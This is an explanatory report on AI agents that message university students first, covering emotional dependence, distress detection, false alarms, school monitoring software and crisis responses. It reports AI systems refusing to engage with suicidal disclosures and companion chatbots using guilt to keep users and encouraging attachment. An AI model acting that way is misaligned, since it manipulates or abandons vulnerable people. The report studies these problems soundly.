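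Sadness at parting is also an imperfect measure of wanting. It rose mostly in the final week, when people were about to lose their daily access, and people can be sad when something ends even if they found it dull. The trial also let people say goodbye to the AI, which took a little extra time. 44% did so, and the odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high as after a single conversation. Some of them may have been being polite, since many people also said goodbye to the coldest version.

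### Does AI make people lonely, or do lonely people use AI?

Surveys regularly find that people who use AI for company are lonelier. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness. Gallup's researchers said they could not tell whether the loneliness or the AI use came first.

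A survey could make a helpful product look harmful if lonely people are more likely to use it. Suppose 200 of 1,000 students are lonely, and that 40% of the lonely students use AI for company but only 10% of the others do. Half of the 160 users would be lonely, compared with 14% of non-users, so AI use would be strongly linked to loneliness even if it had no effect on anyone. If AI helped a quarter of the lonely users stop being lonely, about 38% of users would still be lonely, far more than among non-users.

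*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and heard from 439 of them again about a year later. Those who were more involved with chatbots at the second survey spent less time with people in person and had lower wellbeing. But the researchers measured all three at the same time, so people who had lost friends during the year might have turned to chatbots afterwards. Involvement at the start did not directly predict wellbeing a year later. Of the 439 people, 108 had stopped using Character.AI altogether, which is evidence against the idea that companions make nearly everyone dependent.

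Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and used software to block more than thirty assistants. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.10 standard deviations, and saw people in person more often. Two weeks after the ban ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations.

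This is the best evidence here that AI can displace contact with other people. But it is mostly about ordinary tasks, since relationships and personal reflection made up only 3.2% of participants' conversations. Some participants said they had asked friends or colleagues questions they would normally have asked an AI. Expectations may also have contributed to the result, because people who have agreed to give up AI for a fortnight may decide to call a friend.

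The same trial provides a rough test of withdrawal. Two weeks without AI did not significantly change people's mood or general wellbeing, so the average user did not seem to suffer much without it. However, the trial only accepted people who were willing to stop for $40 a week, which would have kept out some of the most attached. People who had held an account for longer benefited more from stopping, perhaps because they had built more of their routines around AI, but people who used it for more minutes a day did not.

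Other studies find benefits. *CoMPASS*, a benchmark paper discussed below, cites two studies in which chatbots reduced loneliness about as much as human contact. Flourish, the student wellbeing app described earlier, also reduced loneliness compared with a waiting list. By contrast, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial that randomly assigned 183 people to chat with a companion or play word games every day for three weeks. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

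These results can all be true, because a chatbot may relieve an evening's loneliness but, over a year, reduce the number of evenings someone spends with friends. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) similarly summarises the research as showing momentary relief for isolated people, but a risk that chatbots displace time with other people when they become heavy, emotionally dependent users. The average effects in the trials are small in either direction.

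### How many people become strongly attached

OpenAI has estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show heightened emotional attachment to it. At a university where 20,000 students used ChatGPT every week, that would be about 30 students. The true number could be higher, because OpenAI can only detect attachment from what people write, and a student may be very attached without saying so. The rate could also be higher among students who receive supportive messages, if the university selects them because they seem isolated.

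Signs of overreliance are much more common among companion app users. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika. They found at least one of the 14 behaviours they looked for in 63.2% of the conversations. They define overreliance as reliance that becomes compulsive or exclusive, or that weakens someone's independence, for example when a person leaves important decisions to the AI.

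Only 9.8% of the users' messages contained such a behaviour, and the researchers found evidence of harm in 10.5% of the conversations, or about 12 of them. They treat reliance and harm separately because someone can rely heavily on a chatbot during a divorce without being harmed. The volunteers may not be typical of companion users, let alone of students. But the distress can be serious for the people most affected. After the companion app Soulmate closed, some users reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping, according to research cited in the paper.

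A small average effect and severe effects on a few people call for different precautions. A university could accept a small average effect and still need a way to notice a student who writes to its agent forty times a night.

### How messages sent first could add to dependence

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* that many people come to rely on AI for emotional support while using it for something else, much as colleagues become friends by working together. A student might ask ChatGPT to help with an email to her landlord and mention that she is frightened of him. If the reply is comforting, she may return with her next problem. Emotional support accounts for only about 3% of interactions with general-purpose chatbots, but that is still a large number of conversations because these products have so many users.

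The ChatGPT trial partly supports the argument. In the group that chose its own topics, emotional support made up only 9.6% of conversations, but people still became more willing to choose an AI for personal matters. Their shift away from humans was smaller and did not differ significantly from the change in the group with impersonal topics. The evidence that people add AI to their confidants is therefore stronger than the evidence that ordinary use makes them drop human ones.

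An agent that writes first makes this easier, because the student doesn't have to raise the subject. Nobody has measured how much it matters, but such messages could make people more dependent in four ways.

A message can arrive when someone is alone and has nobody else to talk to. If this happens often, she may start to check her phone for one whenever she feels low. The trials may already include some of this effect, since the ChatGPT participants got daily reminders to talk. Miru, the companion app described in the first section, also treats silence as a reason to write, a rule that would send a message to someone who had gone quiet because she was spending the weekend with friends.

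**Memory.** A message that asks how Tuesday's exam went feels more personal than a general greeting. In their policy paper, Shi and colleagues call for limits on how much a chatbot can remember between emotional conversations, because they think memory speeds up attachment. Kirk and colleagues' randomised test gives that view only weak support. People noticed when the AI remembered them and saw it as slightly more of a friend, but memory had almost no effect on most other outcomes. Memory may matter more in an unsolicited message, where a remembered detail is the main sign that the message is meant for the recipient.

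In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people became most attached to the moderately warm version of the AI, while the warmest version put them off. The typical model released in 2025 was fairly close to the moderate version. A company can therefore encourage attachment without building an extremely affectionate chatbot, and a university that uses an ordinary model may get much of the effect. Shi and colleagues found that people whose feelings ChatGPT had validated more often were more likely to prefer AI a month later. This correlation may not be causal, because people with more to confide would naturally receive more validation.

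**Reward for return visits.** Suppose an agent tries two messages. One says that the counselling team has free appointments on Thursday, and the other says, "I've missed our chats." If the designers keep whichever gets more replies, they may well end up with the second without intending to, even if the first does more good. The Chinese course described earlier listed user retention among its goals, and Colaberry, the training company, counts logins and replies as signs of success.

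Shi and colleagues' policy paper cites research which found that companion platforms use manipulative tactics to keep users who try to leave. For example, a student who says she is going to bed might get the answer, "You're leaving already?" She may stay for another ten minutes because she feels guilty, and the company will count this as engagement. A message initiated by the AI could do the same to someone who has stopped replying, by asking whether the AI has upset her. Designers can avoid this. N.E.K.O, another of the companions in the first section, stops making contact after the user says goodbye.

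*CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) tested for this kind of behaviour in eight models that consumers could use for free in April 2026. One AI played four different users, including a recently widowed retiree, in 800 conversations with these models. In most conversations, the simulated user gradually treated the model as more human, expressed more affection for it or depended on it more. Two AI systems, one of them the same model that had played the users, scored whether each reply resisted or encouraged these changes. Among other things, they looked for emotional content that the user had not invited. This included distress at the end of a conversation, the feature closest to a pleading message.

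When the user escalated in all three ways at once, six of the eight models encouraged the attachment significantly more than in ordinary conversations, according to the main judge. The second judge reached a different conclusion in 10 of the 24 planned comparisons, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But both judges ranked the models in the same order, and models from the same company behaved alike, which suggests that companies can reduce the problem through training. The benchmark doesn't measure what happens to real users, and it has no test in which the model writes first.

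### Can messages send people back to friends and staff?

Supporters can reply that an agent could write messages that make people less dependent on it. It could offer to book a meeting with the student's tutor, or suggest that she go to Wednesday's choir rehearsal, and then stop messaging her. People are unlikely to treat an agent as a companion if they can't reply to its messages. If the student makes friends at choir, she will also need the agent less.

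This is a good argument for writing such messages, but people may not act on them. In the Northumbria trial, emails that linked to counselling barely changed the number of students who referred themselves. In the ChatGPT trial, people who were offered support resources more often were more likely to prefer AI at the end and less likely to prefer humans. The people with the most problems probably received the most suggestions, so this doesn't prove that suggestions backfire, but it also gives no sign that they protect people from growing attached to AI.

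Researchers have tried a few changes of design:

- **A less affectionate tone.** In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people found cold versions just as helpful as warm ones, liked them more as the month went on and became less attached. Going too far had a cost, since 15.8% of those who said goodbye to the coldest version felt worse afterwards.
- **Activities that involve other people.** Flourish suggests things like complimenting a friend, but its trial did not test these suggestions separately.
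- **A break from AI.** Zhao and colleagues found more contact in person during a two-week break, but their participants had agreed to it and received payment.

Most of the other ideas remain proposals. In a policy paper, Shi and colleagues propose that companies warn new users that AI may change whom they turn to for support, tell them when a conversation becomes emotional, and regularly encourage them to share their worries with a friend or a professional too. They also want to stop companies from judging emotional conversations by time spent or return visits, require independent audits, and extend companion chatbot laws to general-purpose chatbots.

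Removing the reward for return visits seems the most useful of these for a university, because the university decides how to judge its own system and could start immediately. A notice that a conversation has become emotional is riskier, because a student who has just admitted that she is struggling might read it as a rebuke.

A university could test messages that direct students to other people by comparing three groups. One would get messages that invite a reply to the AI, another would get messages that name a specific person or event, and a third would get no messages. After a term, researchers would ask the students how much time they spent with others and whom they would tell about their next problem. The researchers could then stop all messages for two weeks, while keeping a staff member available to anyone who needed one, and ask the students whether they had missed the messages.

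## How can a system tell that a user may be in distress?

A system can often recognise distress when a student states it plainly. It does worse when she only hints at it over a long conversation, and it gets almost no information if she never replies. Even an accurate detector will raise many false alarms, because few students are in acute distress at any one time.

### What each signal misses

The most direct signal is a statement such as "I don't want to be alive any more." *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) cites a test in which the model DeepSeek-R1 responded appropriately to 96.1% of explicit expressions of suicidal thinking but only 51.9% of implicit ones.

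Many people never make such a statement, even to a doctor. In a study of 35 British GP consultations, also cited by Peart and colleagues, only four patients raised everything they had meant to discuss. People are sometimes more open with a machine, though perhaps not if they know that staff can read their replies.

A screening questionnaire gives everyone the same questions, so it doesn't rely on students to raise the subject. The PHQ-9 includes a question about thoughts of death or self-harm, but the WHO-5 doesn't. About one in six participants at Northumbria scored below 50 on the WHO-5, far too many to treat as emergencies. Any questionnaire misses students who don't answer or who hide how they feel because they fear the consequences. Results also go out of date, so a reassuring score in September is little evidence of how a student feels in November. Holley, Daly and colleagues (2025)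 note in *Evaluating Generative Pretrained Transformer (GPT) models for suicide risk assessment* that suicidal thoughts fluctuate during the day and can lead to an attempt within minutes.

Hints are harder to interpret. A student getting help with an essay might mention that she isn't sleeping, then that she has skipped lunch again, then that she missed Tuesday's class. Each remark is ordinary, but together they are worrying. People also express distress in different ways. In an American survey cited by Peart and colleagues, men reported more anger attacks, substance misuse and risk-taking than women, and when researchers counted these as symptoms, about as many men as women met the criteria for depression. Some people mainly describe physical complaints. A system that looks only for sadness could miss an angry student, or one who keeps asking about headaches.

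Changes in attendance or logins are the least direct signal. A system can detect them even if the student writes nothing, but a miserable student may attend every class, and Northumbria's analytics missed most of the students who reported low wellbeing. Cameras and microphones could also capture facial expressions and tone of voice, but the EU bans most uses of AI to infer emotions this way in education.

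Some supportive messages don't allow replies, so the system has nothing to read afterwards. Even when a reply is possible, a student who ignores the message may be fine, busy or unable to get out of bed. Most students who received East Anglia's short email didn't fill in the form, and the university couldn't tell from this how they felt. A system should record how these students are doing as unknown rather than assume they are well. A university could phone a random sample of them to find out how students who don't respond are usually doing.

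### How a model scores a message

A classifier is a model trained on examples that people have labelled, for instance as "self-harm" or "safe". It gives a new message a score for each category, often between 0 and 1, and the operator chooses a threshold above which the system raises an alert. A score of 0.8 doesn't necessarily mean an 80% chance that the writer is suicidal, so the operator has to check what proportion of people whose messages scored about 0.8 needed help.

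Many of these tools were built to decide whether a message breaks a platform's rules, rather than how much danger its writer is in. *Beyond the Flag* (Krishnan, Ahn and Kim, 2026) tested this difference on 516 posts from a Reddit forum about suicide. A psychiatrist sorted the posts into four levels, from a passing mention of suicide to a past or imminent attempt. The study scored each tool with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of cases a tool finds with the share of its alerts that are right.

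OpenAI's moderation tool scored 0.86 at separating the two more severe levels from the two milder ones. Its average score for identifying the four individual levels was only 0.40, because it chose the most severe level too often. It would therefore be poor at distinguishing someone who vaguely wishes not to exist from someone with a plan, and the two need different help. A general language model scored up to 0.56 when its instructions defined each level in clinical terms. The psychiatrist who rated the posts also wrote those instructions, so some of the improvement may reflect his own criteria for each level.

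A classifier that reads each message separately can't detect a pattern across several messages. Human assessors have made the same mistake. Peart and colleagues cite a Home Office analysis of domestic homicides that found cases where police had assessed each incident on its own. Practitioners in these cases said they might have judged the risk differently if they had considered the earlier assessments together.

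*Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (Areias, Botelho and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed to avoid this problem. Its first model analyzes each new message together with the whole conversation so far. If it flags a possible risk, a second, slower model checks whether the danger is real or whether the user is exaggerating, using a metaphor or describing something from the past. The second model can remove false alarms, but it can't detect cases that the first one missed.

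Certain kinds of writing are especially likely to mislead a detector:

- **Slang.** Some people use coded words, such as "unalive", to get past filters. A detector trained on older text may not recognise the latest ones. References that depend on culture are also difficult. In a study by Wei and colleagues that Peart and colleagues cite, GPT-5 mentioned suicide risk in only 41.7% of its responses to such references, though GPT-4o did so in just 8.3%.
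- **Humour.** "This essay is killing me" is nearly always harmless, but a real disclosure can also come as a joke, so a system can't simply ignore jokes.
- **Second languages.** A student may translate an idiom literally and sound more desperate than she is, or lack the words to explain how bad things are. Krishnan and colleagues used only English posts, and Peart and colleagues wrote their conversations in English in the voice of one young person, so neither study measured how much this matters.
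- **Schoolwork.** An essay on *Hamlet* may contain more about suicide than a message from a student in danger. The system needs to know whether she is writing about herself.

### Tests against clinicians

Two numbers describe how well a detector works. Sensitivity is the share of people at risk whom it flags, and specificity is the share of everyone else whom it correctly leaves alone. According to *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026), most evaluations don't report these figures at thresholds that would be useful in a clinic. Three recent studies did report them:

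| Study | What the models read | Compared with | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holley and colleagues | 125 synthetic journal entries | Five clinicians | 94% | 91% |
| Areias and colleagues | 400 simulated conversations | Five psychologists | 92% | 85% |
| Thomas and colleagues, best setting | 100 real crisis chats | Four counsellors | 31% for very high risk | 92% |

Holley and colleagues combined the judgements of five GPT models. The high scores are for deciding only whether to intervene. When the models chose among four levels of risk, they matched the clinicians' consensus only 65.6% of the time. The research team includes staff of NeuroFlow, which sells a digital health platform. A language model wrote the journal entries, and real students may write less clearly.

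A system built by Areias and colleagues at Sword Health, a digital health company, found 92% of the risky conversations but only 57% of the messages that the psychologists considered risky. One flag is enough to catch a conversation, so the lower figure matters mainly if the flag comes late, because an agent could say something harmful before then. In about a fifth of the risky conversations, the flag came at least two user messages after the psychologists first saw a risk.

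*Large language model performance versus human expert ratings* (Thomas, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) reports much worse results with real chats from krisenchat, a German crisis service for young people. The researchers asked Mixtral, an older open model, to fill in a 16-item checklist of suicide risk factors. It placed 31% of the very-high-risk users in the right category when its instructions included a few worked examples, and only 6% when they didn't.

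These figures partly reflect a harder task, because rating a very-high-risk user as "high" counted as a miss. The model also received only a few excerpts of each chat at a time, although the typical very-high-risk user had sent 370 messages. These difficulties don't explain every mistake. In one case, the model's output included a patient's confirmation that she had a plan for suicide, followed by the conclusion that she hadn't expressed any current suicidal thoughts.

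Newer models seem to detect a crisis earlier. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) compared GPT models in simulated ten-turn conversations. When the user was suicidal, GPT-5-mini scored 8.6 out of 10 for crisis detection on the first turn, while GPT-4o caught up only around the ninth, after the user had made the crisis completely explicit. Suicidal thinking may also be harder to judge than other dangers. *Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment* (Vowels, Vohra and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet on descriptions based on 180 people's own experiences, and both models had more difficulty with suicidality than with partner violence or substance misuse.

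Peart and colleagues tested what happens when signs of distress are spread across a conversation. They and three community mental health support workers wrote a conversation about everyday tasks, such as what to cook with pasta and an egg. They then added five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse, either all in the user's 21st message or one at a time over the 21 messages. The support workers decided how strong a good response should be in each case, and hardly ever expected a weaker one when the signs were spread out.

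GPT-5.5 met the support workers' standard in 59% of conversations when the signs of distress appeared in a single message, but only 3% when they were spread out. Claude Opus 5 fell from 97% to 87%. Most of GPT-5.5's replies to scattered hints suggested some kind of support, but the support workers usually wanted something firmer. The study measured replies, so a model could have detected the problem without mentioning it. It also tested the models without the extra safety systems that companies may add to their products. Still, a test that puts every sign in a single message can make a model look much safer than it would be in an ordinary conversation.

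All these studies use human judgement as the correct answer, but it is uncertain too. Holley and colleagues' five clinicians agreed on the exact level of risk only 56% of the time. Peart and colleagues cite a study of 1,538 people who died by suicide within a year of contact with mental health services. Staff had judged 88% of them to be at low or no immediate risk at their last contact. This doesn't make the staff's judgements worthless, because there are so many low-risk patients that even a small risk to each produces many deaths. But a model that agreed perfectly with clinicians would still miss many of the people who later die by suicide.

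### Why most alerts can be false

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the largest published estimate of how often chatbot users show signs of a crisis. It estimates that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The Australian Psychological Society calculated in *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* that, with 800 million weekly users, this came to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people, respectively.

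These estimates depend on OpenAI's own detection methods. The company warns that small differences in measurement can change them a lot. For example, if its system wrongly flagged one user in 1,000, those mistakes alone would produce a rate of 0.1%. The estimates also leave out people who never mention the problem to ChatGPT, as does the company's estimate of emotional attachment.

The rarity of a crisis makes alerts hard to trust. Suppose 2% of 10,000 students, or 200, are in acute distress, and a detector has 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity. It finds 160 of the 200 and misses 40. It also wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,800 students, which adds 490 false alarms. Staff therefore receive 650 alerts, and about one in four is right. In general, the share of alerts that are right is

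$$\frac{p \times \text{sensitivity}}{p \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-p)(1-\text{specificity})}$$

where *p* is the proportion of students in distress. If only 0.2% are in distress, the same detector is right about once in 32 alerts. Raising specificity to 99% helps a great deal:

| In distress | Specificity | Found | Missed | False alarms | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 95% | 160 | 40 | 490 | About 1 in 4 |
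| 2% | 99% | 160 | 40 | 98 | About 3 in 5 |
| 0.2% | 95% | 16 | 4 | 499 | About 1 in 32 |
| 0.2% | 99% | 16 | 4 | 100 | About 1 in 7 |

Good results in published tests can be misleading when distress is rarer among users than in the test data. In Holley and colleagues' study, 40% of the journal entries called for intervention, and nearly nine in ten of the models' alerts were right. If only 2% of students were in distress, about one in six alerts would be right at the same level of accuracy.

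Repeated checks add false alarms. If the detector ran every week for a 12-week term and its mistakes were independent, it would wrongly flag about 46% of healthy students at least once. In practice, some students' writing style would probably trigger it repeatedly, so it would wrongly flag fewer students but bother them more often.

An operator can usually reduce false alarms by raising the alert threshold, but the detector will then miss more people. Suppose a stricter setting has 99% specificity but only 60% sensitivity. With 2% of students in distress, it avoids 392 false alarms but misses another 40 students. The stricter setting is better only if missing one student does less harm than about ten false alarms.

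The same reasoning gives a rule for individual cases. The system should raise an alert when

$$\text{probability of distress} > \frac{\text{cost of a false alarm}}{\text{cost of a false alarm} + \text{cost of a miss}}$$

If missing a user in distress is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the system should raise an alert when the estimated chance of distress is at least 5%. How bad each error is depends on what the alert sets off. If a false alarm leads to a gentle question, it may take ten seconds of a student's time, so a low threshold makes sense. If it brings the police to her door, it can do lasting harm, so the system should need much stronger evidence before raising that kind of alert.

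### Monitoring what students write

For years, American schools have used software that scans what students write and search for, mostly on school accounts and devices, and alerts adults to possible danger. These products don't usually send supportive messages, but they show how detection works outside a laboratory. *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (O'Daffer and Bloss, 2025) examined the websites of 14 companies that sell them. Ten said they used AI to flag students, twelve monitored students around the clock, and only six reported having people who checked the flags.

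Gaggle, one of the best-known student-monitoring companies, covers about six million students. *‘Why does my boyfriend hit me?’* (Bryan and Lurye, 2025) reports that Gaggle's software sends suspicious text to the company's reviewers, who alert the school if they think the problem might be serious. In Vancouver, Washington, nearly 2,200 students, about 10% of the district's enrolment, had an alert about them in one year. At one arts school, about one in four students did.

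*Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) reports that Gaggle flagged more than 1,200 incidents in Lawrence, Kansas, over ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds to be non-issues, and more than 200 came from homework. One student said Gaggle flagged her over the words "mental health" in a friend's college essay she was editing.

Some mistakes had serious consequences. In Tennessee, a 13-year-old girl's friends teased her about her tan and called her Mexican, and she replied with an offensive joke about killing Mexicans. Gaggle flagged the joke, and police arrested her that morning. Her mother says she was strip-searched and spent the night in a cell. State law required schools to report threats of mass violence, and Gaggle's chief executive said the school hadn't used the software as intended. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 alerts over four years led to 72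 involuntary hospitalisation cases. Some of these may have saved a life, but a lawyer told Lurye that many children remember such examinations as traumatic.

Monitoring has also alerted staff in time to help. A middle-school student near Seattle who may have been a victim of trafficking wrote messages knowing that Gaggle would pass them to staff. A former superintendent described this as a way of asking for help. A Vancouver counsellor said the software was good at catching suicide and self-harm risks, which families often hadn't known about. Lawrence officials say it has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence.

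We can't tell from these cases how many students are safer because of the software. Schools can count false alarms, but they rarely learn about students who were in danger and never triggered an alert, so nobody knows what share of students in danger the software detects. Bryan and Lurye found no independent research showing that it reduces suicide or violence. Vancouver's latest contract costs $328,036 for three years, about as much as one extra counsellor. A fair trial would compare schools that buy the software with schools that spend the same money on staff.

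Monitoring doesn't affect all students equally. O'Daffer and Bloss suggest that students who have only a school laptop face more surveillance because they can't easily write anywhere else. Records that Vancouver released by mistake show that alerts potentially outed at least six students to school staff as gay or transgender. In Durham, North Carolina, an advocate reported that a self-harm alert had led to a student being outed to an unsupportive family. Durham's school board voted in 2023 to stop using Gaggle.

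Students may also stop writing openly. After a girl in Oklahoma learned about Gaggle, she stopped searching for anything personal on her school laptop, including questions about her period. The Vancouver counsellor said that students find workarounds once they know they are being flagged. A detector that works well at first may therefore find fewer students later, and a fall in alerts could mean that students are avoiding what gets flagged.

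## What should a system do when a user may be in distress?

A system that has reason to think a user is in distress should stop its cheerful messages, acknowledge what the user said and ask calmly whether they are safe. It should then offer a local helpline and a named person, alert staff if the risk is serious, tell the user who will hear about it, and make sure somebody follows up. Clinical research supports several of these steps when people carry them out, but the evidence about software comes almost entirely from simulated conversations.

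### The steps in order

The system should first cancel scheduled messages, because doing so does little harm if the alarm is false. A university may use one program to send weekly encouragement and another to answer replies. A student who wrote last night that she can't cope could then wake up to "Make today count!" and conclude that nobody had paid attention to what she said. *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) lists repeated reassurance while risk is rising as one of the ways an acceptable conversation becomes unsafe.

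The reply should then refer to what she wrote. Peart and colleagues cite research in which women described giving up on further help after a GP was dismissive or judgmental. Language models can have a similar fault. *Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models with disclosures of suicidal thoughts and self-harm, and found that the risky replies came mainly from inattention to the disclosure, along with refusals to engage. A model that refuses avoids saying anything harmful, but it turns away someone who may have told nobody else.

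The evidence suggests that asking about suicide does not put the idea into someone's head, though many people worry that it will. Gould and colleagues (2005), in *Evaluating Iatrogenic Risk of Youth Suicide Screening Programs*, gave 2,342 high school students in New York State a survey either with or without questions about suicide. Two days later, the students who had answered those questions were no more distressed or suicidal than the others. This was also true of students who had symptoms of depression or had attempted suicide before. Dazzi and colleagues (2014), in *Does asking about suicide and related behaviours induce suicidal ideation?*, reviewed 13 studies, none of which found a significant increase in suicidal thoughts. But the researchers in these studies could arrange help. An agent that asks about suicide at night and cannot get help for a user who says yes might well do harm.

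The question should be plain, such as "Are you thinking about ending your life?", because the answer determines how urgently someone needs to act. An expert group convened by the American Association of Suicidology, also cited by Peart and colleagues, advised getting immediate help when someone threatens suicide, looks for ways to do it, or talks or writes about death. It advised contacting a mental health professional about hopelessness, withdrawal, and changes in sleep or mood.

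A helpline number has to work where the student is. A student in Leeds needs something like Samaritans on 116 123, not the American crisis line, 988. Any person the message names should be someone who will answer, and the message should say when they are available. A tired and frightened student told only to "contact student services" has to find the right web page and then explain herself to a stranger.

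Staff don't need to hear about every sad message. The expert group's distinction suggests that the system should send an immediate alert for any sign of suicidal intent, and a message to the wellbeing team for the next working day if a student sounds hopeless but says she is safe. The system should tell the student which it is doing and who will read what. If she finds out only when a member of staff phones, she may feel tricked into confiding, and she is unlikely to be as open again.

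The evidence for following up comes from the caring contacts described earlier. Staff who knew the patient sent the most successful ones, so a person should probably make the follow-up call. The call should still happen even if the student says the next morning that she was only tired, since she may be embarrassed.

### A reply at 2 a.m.

Suppose a university's agent has sent a student the message "You've got this!" At 2 a.m. she answers, "I really haven't. I can't see the point of carrying on with any of this." She may mean her dissertation or her life. Four systems could handle her reply very differently:

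| System | What she gets | What staff know at 9 a.m. |
|---|---|---|
| No-reply address | Nothing, or a notice that nobody reads the inbox | Nothing |
| Chatbot that keeps encouraging | More kind words | Nothing, unless someone reads the logs |
| Bare helpline number | A way to reach a trained listener tonight | Nothing |
| Handover to on-call staff | A question about her safety, a helpline and a person | What she said and what happened next |

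The no-reply address may be the worst of the four, because the university wrote to her first, in a friendly tone, and she has reason to think someone will read her reply. If she hears nothing back, she may take the silence as the university's answer. A university that can't handle replies should say so in the original message and avoid wording that invites them.

The encouraging chatbot may make her feel better briefly, and that may be all she needs if she was only complaining about her dissertation, but it never checks whether that is the case. It could also make matters worse by telling her "You're stronger than you think!" when she has just said the opposite.

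A phone number alone is much better than either, because it lets her reach a person who can talk at 2 a.m. But she has to make the call, and she may read a number with no other words as a way of getting rid of her. The university could easily add one sentence that acknowledges her message and one that asks about her safety.

With a handover, the agent tells the student that it is an automated system, says it sounds as if things feel hopeless tonight, and asks whether she is thinking about ending her life. It gives her the helpline number and says that Priya, the adviser on call, can see the conversation. If the student answers that she meant her dissertation, Priya can let her sleep and email her in the morning. If she says yes or that she isn't sure, Priya phones her straight away, asks where she is and whether anyone is with her, and calls an ambulance if she is in immediate danger.

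If the student doesn't answer, she may be asleep or in danger. Priya can phone, and if nobody picks up, she has to decide whether to send someone. For a student in university accommodation, a night warden knocking on the door is less frightening than the police. The university should decide in advance how to handle this, so that an adviser who has just woken up doesn't have to work it out alone.

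### How well models respond

In an earlier study, *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*, Moore and colleagues (2025) gave models short scenarios involving common mental health symptoms. In one, a user who had just lost a job asked a factual question that hinted at a plan for suicide. Peart and colleagues report that the models responded inappropriately to at least 20% of the scenarios on average, compared with 7% for sixteen human therapists. Moore and colleagues also found that models expressed more stigma towards people with schizophrenia or alcohol dependence than towards people with depression, so a student who mentions hearing voices could get a colder reply than one who mentions feeling low.

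In 2025, McBain and colleagues at RAND, a research institute, put 30 questions about suicide to several models. The models consistently avoided answering the most dangerous questions directly, but their answers to the other questions didn't become more cautious as the risk increased. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) reports a similar 30-question test of newer models. Gemini 3 Flash answered directly 22% of the time, Kimi K2 27%, and GPT-5 models more often. A low rate of direct answers isn't necessarily good, because someone who asks how common suicide is among students may be writing an essay or worried about a friend, and deserves an answer in either case.

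The newest evaluations focus on what a good reply should contain. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) uses 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm, in which clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side. Each conversation had its own checklist, with more points for the most important items. The researchers scored 25 models using three AI judges, whose verdicts they had compared with clinicians'.

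The best model earned 88.4% of the points and the median model 71.4%. Models were very good at avoiding harm but much worse at helping. The median score was 98% for not moralising and 94.5% for harmless content, but only 70% for directing people to support and 46% for de-escalation, or helping to calm a crisis. Models did no better when the user was already acting on a plan than when they were only thinking about it.

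In 35.3% of the conversations where a model fully recognised the crisis, it left out at least one step towards help that the clinicians wanted. The researchers examined 200 of the conversations with a missing step and found that the model still offered some route to human help in 94.5% of them. If the sample is typical, models gave no route at all in about 2% of the crises they recognised. Most of the other failures were incomplete or generic advice, such as suggesting that the user seek support without naming the right service.

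Long replies also earned more points. The top model's median reply was 747 words, compared with 320 for the typical model, and a simple adjustment for length moved that model from first to seventh. A student in crisis may not read such a long reply. An automated message of two or three short sentences with a question would probably be more useful than one that covers every item on the checklist.

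*K-Bench* makes a similar distinction between sounding supportive and finding out what is wrong. Vowels and colleagues tested 33 models, in 125 configurations, with 200 simulated patients in conversations of up to 20 turns. Scores averaged 99.8 out of 100 for clinical judgement and 79.9 for exploring the risk, for example by asking about it. The scores for exploring risk ranged from 22.1 to 93.1. Instructions to behave like a therapist mainly helped the weaker models, and extra reasoning didn't help on average. GPT-4o both played the patients and marked the conversations, although its marks agreed closely with clinicians'.

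GPT-5.5 had the highest overall score in *K-Bench*, yet it nearly always fell short in Peart and colleagues' test when the signs of distress were spread out. The tests used different settings and standards, but a likely reason for the gap is that *K-Bench*'s simulated patients had come to talk about their troubles, while Peart and colleagues' user wanted help with dinner. A student who answers a wellbeing message is closer to the *K-Bench* patients, while one who mentions to a study assistant that she has stopped eating is closer to the user who wanted help with dinner. A university therefore shouldn't assume that a good score in one setting carries over to the other.

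Making models refuse less is not enough to fix their replies. Goel and colleagues examined the internals of six open models and found signs that a disclosure of suicidal thoughts can trigger the same mechanism as a harmful request. Suppressing that mechanism made the models engage more, but didn't reliably make their replies safer and may have made them riskier. Safety filters can also misfire. Rein and colleagues found that one model, as its provider served it, returned an empty reply in 34.2% of conversations in which the user was becoming more agitated, but in only 0.8% of those about planning suicide.

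### Why long conversations are harder

Peart and colleagues note that OpenAI has acknowledged its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation grows. One likely reason is that a language model bases each reply on all the text before it. After two hundred friendly messages about essays and recipes, the most natural continuation is another like them, and one worrying sentence has little influence on the reply. If the conversation becomes too long for the model to process at once, the product may also drop or summarise the earliest parts, which may include a disclosure from last week.

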